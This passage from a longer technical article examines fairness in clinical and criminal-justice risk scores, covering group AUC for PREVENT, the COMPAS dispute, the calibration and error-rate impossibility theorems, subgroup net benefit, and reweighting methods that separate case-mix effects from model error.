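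| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group values are nearly the same across ethnic and racial groups, but the group-level values differ by up to 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new measure reveals disparities that within-group comparisons miss. They also report that the time-to-event gap between public and private insurance is 0.104 within groups and 0.186 at group level.

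But the two versions differ on which groups are worse off. PREVENT appears to rank Hispanic patients worse than non-Hispanic patients in the yes/no version and better in the time-to-event version. The same reversal occurs for Asian patients compared with Black and White patients. For patients with public insurance, the group-level measure is 0.149 higher than the within-group measure in the yes/no version and 0.053 lower in the time-to-event version. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as "related but not identical", which understates the conflict.

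The time-to-event and yes/no versions should agree fairly closely, because so few people had an event that nearly every pair in either version contains one person with an event and one without. The within-group values do agree, differing by at most 0.016. Follow-up could make the versions differ somewhat. The time-to-event version leaves out pairs in which one person's records end before the other's event, while the yes/no version counts anyone without a recorded event as event-free. If groups differ in how long their records run, the two versions will weight the mixed pairs differently. But follow-up would have to differ greatly between groups to explain a drop from 0.825 to 0.630.

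A more likely cause is that each version averaged over only one kind of mixed pair. Groups A and B from the threshold example show what this would do, again with an exact score:

| Pairs used | Group A (base rate 16%) | Group B (base rate 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both people are in the group | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| The person with the outcome is in the group | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The person without the outcome is in the group | 0.77 | 0.64 |
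| At least one person is in the group | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The group with the lower base rate looks badly served if a calculation fixes the group of the person with the outcome, but well served if it fixes the group of the person without the outcome. The paper's stated definition corresponds to the last row, where the groups are almost equal.

The published yes/no values appear to be averages over pairs in which the group's member has the event, while the time-to-event values appear to be averages over pairs in which the group's member stays well for longer. This is an inference from the pattern, but it could be checked against the code that Wang and colleagues have released.

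The inference holds only if Hispanic and Asian patients have lower base rates than the rest, and people with public insurance have a higher one. The paper gives no event rates by group. In another cohort, *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* found atherosclerotic disease in 4.5% of White, 3.5% of Hispanic and 2.1% of Asian patients. Public insurance in the US includes Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, so people with public insurance probably have more events.

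Kallus and Zhou had already calculated both one-sided averages for four datasets, and in all four the two averages ranked the groups in opposite orders. In data from the Framingham heart study, their model had a within-group AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. The average over pairs in which the group's member developed heart disease was 0.785 for men and 0.756 for women. The average over pairs in which the group's member did not was 0.755 for men and 0.783 for women. Each difference is only about twice the standard error of the values compared, so chance could explain it, but both are in the direction expected if men have the higher base rate.

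An earlier test of PREVENT by sex, in *Towards Fair Predictions*, shows how much the result depends on this choice. For atherosclerotic disease, the concordance was about 0.80 when the person who stayed well for longer was a woman and about 0.70 when that person was a man. The sex of the person who had the event first made almost no difference. PREVENT therefore appears to work much better for women than for men if one groups the pairs by who stayed well for longer, but about equally well for both if one groups them by who had the event first.

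The group-level values are therefore poor evidence that PREVENT treats Hispanic or Asian patients unfairly, or that it favours them. The result for public insurance is more worrying, because the within-group value is low in both versions (0.676 and 0.683), compared with 0.787 for private insurance in the time-to-event version. This may be partly because people on Medicare are close in age, which would narrow their risk spread. The group-level AUC of 0.825 hides the poor ranking within the group because mixed pairs that are easy to order make up for it, as they do in a pooled AUC.

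Comparisons between groups are important when everyone faces the same threshold, as Wang and colleagues say. But calibration within each group tests more directly whether that group's scores are too high or too low, and they warn that their measure does not capture calibration and should not be used alone. *Towards Fair Predictions* argues that cross-group ranking matters most when people compete for something scarce, such as a place on a waiting list. It matters less for cheap preventive care that is open to everyone who qualifies, where calibration and error rates at the threshold may matter more.

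Even when a risk score is exact, one could reasonably object to how it is used to allocate scarce resources. Petersen and colleagues give an example in which the risks are exact, the AUC is the same within each group, and the base rates are one third and two thirds. At some thresholds, one group's share of the people selected is far from its share of the people with the outcome.

Base rates may not fully explain differences in PREVENT's performance between groups. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) found consistent ranking performance across subgroups in Duke's health records, but the equations modestly underestimated risk. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, quotes them as reporting "calibration disparities in disadvantaged populations" and advising health systems to check calibration in each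 subgroup before using the equations. If a group's predicted risks are too low, some of its members will miss treatment at a shared threshold, and part of any gap between groups will come from a fault in the score.

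## What the fairness impossibility theorems show about base rates

The best-known conflict between calibration and equal error rates concerns COMPAS, a risk score that Broward County used for decisions about release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disagreed. Both sides' figures were correct, and the dispute prompted several researchers to ask at about the same time whether any score could have been calibrated and also had equal error rates.

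### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated a score of 5 or more as a flag and counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
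| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely not to have been flagged. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that flagged defendants reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups. The scores were also about equally well calibrated for the two groups. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

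There was little dispute about how well COMPAS ranked defendants. ProPublica found a concordance index of 0.623 for Black defendants and 0.625 for white defendants, and Northpointe's own study had found 0.67 and 0.69. If the score is treated as a yes-or-no flag, ProPublica's counts give an AUC of 0.64 for both groups. COMPAS therefore ranked defendants about equally well within each group, though not very well, while making very different errors about the two groups.

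### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any method that sorts people into bins by their recorded characteristics and gives everyone in a bin the same probability as a score. They define three conditions for two groups:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, if a bin has score *v*, a share *v* of the people in it have the outcome.
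- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem shows that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the characteristics allow perfect prediction, so that everyone's risk is either 0% or 100%. This is true whether an algorithm or a judge assigns the scores.

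The proof needs only one equation. Let π be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to π. That overall average is also a weighted average of x and y, so

(1 − π)x + πy = π, which rearranges to (1 − π)x = π(1 − y).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is below 1, dividing both sides of (1 − π)x = π(1 − y) by (1 − π)(1 − y) gives x/(1 − y) = π/(1 − π). If the base rates differ, this equation can't hold for both groups, because the left side is the same for both while the right side, the odds of the outcome, is different. Therefore y must be 1, which makes x zero and the prediction perfect.

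Real scores never meet these conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

However, this bound shrinks slowly as the error gets smaller. The proof uses f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4), which is about 0.105 for an error of 1% and 0.32 for an error of 5%. With a 5% error, the approximate theorem therefore does not rule out near-balance for groups whose base rates differ by 12 percentage points, as in the COMPAS data. Other arguments might give a tighter bound. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites empirical work in which models could meet several criteria together if small violations were allowed,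 and more accurate models could do so more often.

### Error rates at a threshold

The second theorem, from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), concerns flags instead of average scores. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The last row of the COMPAS table shows the PPV.

Among N people, πN have the outcome, and the threshold correctly flags π(1 − FNR)N of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly flags (1 − π) × FPR × N people, where FPR is the false positive rate. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

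FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ (unless the flags contain no false positives at all). In an invented example, each group has 1,000 members, a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 35%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
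| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

Both groups have two wrong flags for every three right ones. But the group with the higher base rate has more right flags, and therefore more wrong ones, among fewer people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is higher. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes error rates for a calibrated score with the same two base rates. In its example, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared threshold.

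In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from Black defendants' higher odds of reoffending, 1.38 from the larger share of Black reoffenders who were flagged, and 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants. These factors do not separate causes. A riskier group usually has more people above any given threshold, so the factor of 1.38 may also come partly from the difference in risk.

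Chouldechova describes three ways to trade these quantities against one another. The first keeps PPV equal and matches the false positive rates, but the false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise from 28% to about 70%. The second keeps PPV equal and matches the false negative rates, but lets the false positive rates differ. The third matches both error rates and lets PPV differ, for example by using a separate threshold for each group. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the identity gives them a PPV of 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be preferable in some cases, because each of the others helps one set of people, such as those who don't reoffend, and may harm another.

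### Risk spread and infra-marginality

Both theorems are about groups with unequal base rates. Error rates often differ between groups with equal base rates too, because they also depend on how risk is spread within each group.

Take the invented Groups A and B whose base rates were both 10%, with risks of 2% or 18% in A and 6% or 14% in B. Everyone's score is their exact risk. At a threshold of 15%, the score flags half of Group A and nobody in Group B:

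| Per 1,000 people, threshold 15% | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 0 |
| People with the outcome | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold to 10% would flag the riskier half of each group, but the flagged people would then have an 18% risk in A and a 14% risk in B. Calibrated scores can therefore have unequal PPVs even when base rates are equal, as Chouldechova also notes.

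Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions can also fail when groups have equal base rates. If a score is calibrated, π is a group's base rate and V is the variance of its scores, then the average score is π + V/π among people with the outcome and π − V/(1 − π) among people without it. Groups with equal base rates are therefore balanced only if V is also equal. People with the outcome have an average score of 16.4% in Group A but 11.6% in Group B. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score always achieves balance. This makes V zero in both groups, but the score then cannot tell people apart.

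Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude more broadly that holding everyone to the same standard can produce different error rates when groups have different risk distributions. Suppose that detaining a defendant does as much harm as *c* violent crimes. Detaining someone with risk *r* then has an expected net benefit of *r* − *c*, which is positive only if *r* is above *c*. If the harm of detention is the same for everyone, the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above *c*. Each group's error rates under this policy depend partly on how many of its members are far above or below that threshold.

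Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and they first met it in tests for discrimination by human decision-makers. Such tests check whether a decision-maker uses the same standard for both groups, and the relevant evidence comes from people at the margin, who only just qualify. An error rate averages over many people who are far from the margin. When the decision-maker is an algorithm, one can look at the threshold directly.

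Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to build a model of violent reoffending, and chose a single threshold that detained 30% of defendants. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not commit a violent offence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then found the best separate thresholds by race that equalised these false positive rates while still detaining 30% overall. This raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7% compared with the single threshold, which would have released 14% of the people now detained. Equalising the detention rates instead raised violent crime by an estimated 9%.

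These estimates depend on arrest records and on one county's defendants, but the direction of the effect follows from the argument. If a single threshold prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions, no other rule can prevent more with the same number.

Still, a single threshold doesn't guarantee fair treatment, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an example of deliberate discrimination. Black and white defendants both have a base rate of 20%, and the threshold for jail is 30%. A decision-maker uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet only Black defendants can go to jail. The decision-maker created the difference in risk spread by discarding information, which could also happen through negligence.

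The infra-marginality argument therefore shows that unequal error rates can arise without a double standard, but not that a particular score is free of one. Establishing that requires looking at what information went into the score and whether more was available for one group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that greater accuracy limits infra-marginality, including within each group, so better information also reduces the problem.

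### The scope of the theorems

None of these results prevents a score from having equal AUCs in groups with different base rates. COMPAS had nearly equal AUCs in such groups. Group A and its earlier variant, in which each person who had the outcome was replaced by nine copies, have exactly the same AUC despite their different base rates. Rescaling the variant's scores to about 16% and 66% makes them calibrated again.

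A common summary of the theorems, that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ, is true of average scores but not always of error rates at a threshold. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), for instance, describes earlier work this way. In this example, a threshold of 17% gives the original Group A and the copied group the same false positive rate (46%) and false negative rate (10%), even though their scores are calibrated and their base rates are 10% and 50%. Their PPVs differ, at 18% and 66%. The equality is easily lost, since lowering the threshold to 15% would flag everyone in the copied group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* mentions a more deliberate approach, which keeps the risk score calibrated and equalises error rates when scores are turned into decisions.

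The theorems also cannot explain why a score has a lower AUC in one group than another. Balance and PPV depend on the size of the scores or the position of a threshold, neither of which affects the AUC. The gap in AUC between Groups A and B came from risk spread, which is not part of either theorem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues see little theoretical reason to expect equal AUCs, since the true risks may be easier to rank in one group. Explaining a gap in AUC requires comparing the groups' risk distributions or investigating which causal process makes their base rates differ.

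The theorems also don't establish which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the theorems mainly show conflicts between flawed definitions of fairness, so the dilemma may be smaller than many researchers believe.

### The case for equal error rates

The argument for balance concerns defendants who would stay out of trouble. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it seems wrong for these defendants to receive higher scores on average in one group than in another.

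Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than unflagged ones. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, then at the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would get about 2.4 months more because of the difference in false negative rates. These differences would favor Black defendants if a flag brought help instead of punishment, as it can when probation officers use scores to decide who needs support.

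Differences in criminal record account for only part of the COMPAS gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of being flagged. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they still had 1.72 times the odds. The burden therefore falls unequally even on people with similar records. This does not establish a double standard, because COMPAS uses more than 100 factors and the adjustment covers only a few.

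A more basic objection to treating base rates as an excuse is that these data record arrests rather than offending. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the recorded base rates will exaggerate the difference between groups, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating that group's relative risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept the concern but consider it less serious for violent crime, where the racial make-up of people arrested resembles what victims report. That reply is weaker for ProPublica's main figures, which include arrests for much less serious offences.

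### The case for calibration

If a score is not calibrated within groups, the same number corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a score of seven differently depending on the defendant's race. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as the main reason for counting calibration as a form of fairness.

In medicine the argument is mostly about benefit to the patient. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, point out that if a model is calibrated for every group, and the benefits and harms of treatment are the same for everyone, the same treatment threshold is best for each group. Making error rates equal across groups usually means treating some people whom treatment is expected to harm, or not treating others whom it is expected to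 help.

They tested this with models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors use these risk estimates to decide who should take statins. Training the models to reduce differences between groups typically benefited no group more than ordinary training with a well-chosen threshold did. The result assumes that the records measure disease equally well in every group and that there is no limit on how many people can be treated.

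Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar argument about crime. In most violent crimes, the victim knows the offender, so a community bears many of the burdens of detaining its members but also receives many of the benefits. If those burdens and benefits are the same for everyone, a single threshold is best for each community as well as for society as a whole. In the later version of their paper, written with three co-authors, they find that common fairness definitions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning some other policy would be better on all the goals in question.

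This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that costs are equal across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detention might do more social harm in some groups than in others, which could justify separate thresholds. The law may still forbid separate thresholds for racial groups.

The best criterion may also depend on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. These are sensible starting points, but the example of Group B shows a problem with the first. To stop missing Group B's cases, a clinic would have to flag people at 14% risk, even though it has judged treatment worthwhile only above 15%.

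### Comparing net benefit

One alternative is to measure how much good a score does in each group. Net benefit does this by counting the people whom a threshold correctly flags and subtracting a penalty for those it wrongly flags. The penalty depends on the threshold, as in the ADNEX example. With a threshold of *t*, each wrong flag subtracts t/(1 − t) times as much as a right flag adds, or about 0.18 times as much at 15%.

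For every 1,000 people in Group A, the 15% threshold gives 90 correct flags and 410 incorrect ones, for a net benefit of 90 − 72 = 18. In Group B it flags nobody, so the net benefit is zero. Flagging B's riskier half would give 70 correct flags and 430 incorrect ones, for a net benefit of about −6. Flagging nobody in Group B is therefore the better choice, even though it misses every case, unless new information separates the group's members.

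Ordinary net benefit has a drawback when one compares groups. If nobody receives treatment, it is zero in every group, although a group with a higher base rate suffers more from the lack of treatment. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore put the base rate back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ/N) × [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)].

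TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong flags, N is the size of the group, and λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). On the overall measure, 1 means the outcome places no burden on the group, and 0 means everyone has the outcome and nobody gets treatment.

In their first case study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. People with a risk above 15% would join a lifestyle programme, which the researchers assume prevents 58% of cases. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a model that uses ethnicity as a predictor.

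| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between white and Asian people from 421 to 373. Without ethnicity as a predictor, it underestimated risk among Asian people and their net benefit was 32 lower, which removed most of their gain. Calibration had already revealed the underestimate, but net benefit gave an estimate of how much it mattered. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme would also have narrowed the gap, but only by making both groups worse off.

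These are projections, since nobody joined a programme because of the model. They also assume that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group and that the records identify diabetes equally well in each. The larger gains in groups where diabetes is more common are partly to be expected, because more people in those groups have risks above 15%. Base rates still influence subgroup net benefit, and this is intended, because the measure treats a higher burden of disease as part of what a fair policy should address.

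In the second case study, there isn't enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted lung cancer within six years among 480,488 people and assumed that screening anyone with a risk above 1.5% would reduce deaths from the disease by 20%. Screening produced the largest gain in the most deprived fifth of the population, about 5 per 10,000, and narrowed the gap in net benefit between the highest and lowest groups from 42 to 38.

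With no limit on scans, each group can have the threshold that is best for it without taking anything from another group. If a health service can scan only 3% of people, it has to choose between the greatest total benefit and the greatest benefit for the most deprived, unless it pays for more scans. Across the best available combinations of thresholds, the total benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. Giving that fifth priority would therefore have reduced the total benefit very little.

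## Testing the explanation by simulation and reweighting

Researchers have two main ways to tell whether a group's low AUC comes from a narrow risk spread or from a model that wrongly weighs the characteristics of people in the group. They can calculate the AUC the model would reach in the group if its predictions were right, or reweight people so that the groups have the same make-up. Most of these methods were developed in medicine to find out why a model did worse at a new hospital, but they work equally well for groups within one population.

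### Three AUCs for one group

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong weights. In *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016) gave a formula for one such benchmark, the model-based AUC, which is the AUC a model would have if its predicted risks were exactly right.

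The calculation uses predicted risks, not observed outcomes. A person with a predicted risk of 18% counts as 0.18 of a person with the outcome and 0.82 of a person without it, and these fractions weight the pairs used to compute the AUC. The earlier hand count for Group A, with 10 expected cases in the low-risk half and 90 in the high-risk half, used the same method. An alternative is to simulate outcomes from the predicted risks many times and average the resulting AUCs.

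If the model-based AUC is lower in one group than in another, the model's predictions imply that the first group is harder to rank. If a group's observed AUC is lower than its model-based AUC, the predictions exaggerate the differences between its members.

A third figure, the refitted AUC, shows whether different weights would rank the group better. To calculate it, researchers keep the same predictors but re-estimate their weights from the group's own data. If the refitted AUC is well above the observed one, the original weights suit the group badly. If it is no higher, those predictors can't rank the group any better, at least in a model of the same form.

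Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested these comparisons on simulated patients. They built a model with one normally distributed predictor and applied it to three new populations. The table gives median results from 1,000 simulations with 200 patients in each sample.

| New population | Spread of predictor (SD) | Effect of predictor (log odds) | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC |
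|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| More varied, weaker effect | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Less varied, same effect | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the observed and model-based AUCs both fell although the model was right. In the middle row, the model was wrong, but the observed AUC did not change. The patients varied 1.5 times as much while the predictor had two thirds of its original effect, so the spread of true log odds stayed the same. Only the model-based AUC revealed the problem. Equal AUCs in two groups therefore do not prove that a model fits both.

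Nieboer and colleagues ran the simulations to evaluate a rival method, a permutation test that reduces the comparison to one p-value. The test shuffles patients between the original and new samples, rebuilds the model each time, and checks whether the real AUC is unusually low. With 200 patients, it found the AUC unusually low in 2% of the simulations where the weights were wrong and in 39% of those where only the case mix had changed. The second figure was 18% with 40 patients, so it got worse with more data.

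The refitted AUC could add nothing in these simulations, because reweighting a single predictor doesn't change anyone's rank. It is more useful in the paper's real example, a model that predicts death within six months of a head injury from age, movement response and pupil reaction. The model had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it. In 14 other studies the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. Four of them show how differently these figures can arise:

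| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The first three datasets have almost the same observed AUC. In SLIN, the AUC was lower because the patients were more alike than in the original trial. In SAP, the patients were more varied, which should have raised the AUC to 0.74. Refitting the model recovers the whole shortfall, so the original weights were wrong for these patients. In HIT II, refitting recovers only half of the shortfall, which suggests that the three predictors also carried less information. In APOE, they carried much more information than the model assumed. Refitted values are somewhat too high because a model does best on the data used to set its weights, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

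The permutation test raised an alarm in four of the 14 studies, but Nieboer and colleagues attributed the fall in AUC in one of the four, SLIN, mainly to case mix. The test raised no alarm in the other ten, although the researchers found that wrong weights had a substantial influence in eight of them.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, give a simple example. In the reference group, a single predictor has a standard deviation of 1, each one-unit increase in it raises the log odds by 1, and the model is exactly right. In the other groups, the predictor's spread, its effect, or both are half as large, but the model stays the same.

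| Group | Spread | Effect | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Narrower spread | 0.5 | 1 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Weaker effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The gap between the reference group and the last group is 0.156. The model-based AUC accounts for the drop from 0.740 to 0.641, so 0.099 of the gap comes from case mix. The remaining 0.057, from 0.641 to 0.584, comes from the model. (The identity for calibrated scores gives about 0.634 and 0.570 instead of 0.641 and 0.584, presumably because the published figures come from a simulated sample. The split is much the same.)

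But this split depends on the order of the steps. If the effect weakens first and the spread narrows afterwards, the model part is 0.099 and the case-mix part is 0.057. Case mix then explains 37% of the gap instead of 63%, and neither order is more correct. A claim that "most" of a gap comes from case mix may therefore depend partly on which step comes first.

The example also shows that narrow risk spread and a bad model can both contribute to a gap. The second and third groups have exactly the same distribution of true risk. People in the second group are similar on the predictor, while those in the third vary as much as the reference group, but the predictor is more weakly related to their risk. A person in the third group with a predicted risk of 88% has a true risk of 73%. Rescaling the predictions would correct this but leave the AUC at 0.641. A better model therefore can't always recover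 the "model part" of a gap. That requires either a refitted AUC higher than the observed one or new predictors.

Comparing model-based and observed AUCs can also miss errors. If a model understates everyone's odds by the same factor, the two AUCs remain very close. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore compare the full ROC curves and check the average predicted risk against the base rate. They prove that a model is calibrated if, in the population, the two curves match and the average predicted risk equals the base rate.

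### Range restriction in ability tests

Psychologists found the same problem in ability tests and call it range restriction. An employer can compare test scores with job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired mostly high scorers, their scores vary little, and the correlation with performance will be weak even if the test predicts performance well among all applicants. Range restriction is one possible explanation when a test's correlation with performance is lower in some ethnic groups than in others.

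If the correlation among all applicants is r, and the spread of scores among those hired is u times the spread among applicants, the correlation among those hired is

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

This assumes that the same straight line relates scores to performance over the whole range, with the same scatter around it. A correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.33 if u is 0.6.

Correcting for range restriction can leave part of a gap unexplained. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.50 in one group with no restriction. In another group, u is 0.6 and the correlation among those hired is 0.25. Using the formula to estimate the correlation among that group's applicants gives 0.40. Range restriction then explains 0.15 of the 0.25 gap. The other 0.10 needs a different explanation, such as a weaker link between scores and performance or less accurate ratings of that group's work. The correction also requires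 the spread of scores among each group's own applicants, because using one figure for everyone could create or hide a gap.

### Making two samples alike

Reweighting makes a new sample resemble the original one by counting some of the people in it more than others. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (de Jong and colleagues, 2023) starts with a membership model, which estimates from a person's characteristics how likely they are to belong to each sample. Each person in the new sample gets a weight equal to their chance of belonging to the original sample divided by their chance of belonging to the new one, so someone with chances of 75% and 25% gets a weight of 3. In the AUC, each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two members' weights.

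In the earlier variant of Group A, 90% of people were at high risk and the AUC was 0.55, compared with 0.72 in the original group. Giving each low-risk person a weight of 5 and each high-risk person a weight of 5/9 gives the two risk levels equal total weight, as in the original group, and the AUC returns to 0.72. If it had stayed below 0.72, the difference in case mix could not have fully explained the gap.

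de Jong and colleagues applied the method to eight models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 12 sets of patients. After reweighting, the AUCs varied less between the 12 sets, so part of the variation had come from case mix. An earlier abstract of the work, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), adds that the average AUC hardly changed. It also reports that the calibration slopes, which measure whether a model exaggerates differences in risk, varied *more* after reweighting. The predictors therefore had different effects in different places, and differences in case mix had partly concealed this.

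How much case mix explained seems to depend on the details of the analysis. In *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, a set of slides on an early version of the analysis, Debray reported that case mix accounted for most of the variation in AUC only for the simplest model, which used a single blood test. It did not explain the variation for models with two or more predictors.

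The simulations in the 2023 paper show that the membership model has to allow for curved relationships, since simpler versions gave biased results. They also show that the samples have to overlap. For example, weighting can't make a care home resemble a whole town if nobody in the home is under 80.

### Which differences reweighting can explain

Reweighting requires choosing what to make equal between groups. Pfohl and colleagues work out which choice removes a performance gap under different assumptions about how the groups differ. They consider two directions of cause and effect, much as van Amsterdam does for prognosis and diagnosis, and describe three kinds of group difference for each.

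If people's characteristics cause the outcome:

- **Covariate shift**: the groups have different characteristics, but the same characteristics carry the same risk in both.
- **Outcome shift**: the groups have the same mix of characteristics, but those characteristics carry different risks.
- **Complex shift**: both differ.

If the outcome causes the characteristics, as a disease causes symptoms:

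- **Label shift**: the base rates differ, but people with the outcome look the same in both groups, as do people without it.
- **Presentation shift**: the base rates are equal, but the outcome shows itself differently.
- **Complex shift**: both differ.

In all six, group membership is associated with unrecorded causes, such as living conditions, but is not itself a cause.

Pfohl and colleagues then consider two versions of the best possible predictor (the ideal model described earlier). One uses only people's recorded characteristics, and the other also uses group membership. The table covers the first version. A "no" means that even this predictor does not guarantee the property.

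| Difference between groups | Does a score carry the same risk in each group? | Are error rates equal at every threshold? | What explains a performance gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | yes | no | characteristics, or the score |
| Label shift | no | yes | the outcome |
| The other four | no | no | none of these alone |

Here, a variable "explains" a gap between groups if, among people with the same value of that variable, scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution in every group. Giving the groups the same distribution of that variable then equalizes any performance measure based on scores and outcomes.

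If the best predictor also uses group membership, a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group in all six cases in the table, and the distribution of scores explains any remaining gap. But equal error rates are no longer guaranteed in any of the cases, even under label shift. In that case, the predictor becomes more accurate by giving people with the same symptoms a higher risk if their group has a higher base rate, which makes the groups' error rates differ.

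To test an explanation, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group. Each person's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with the same value of the chosen variable belongs to the group. The test statistic is

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population.

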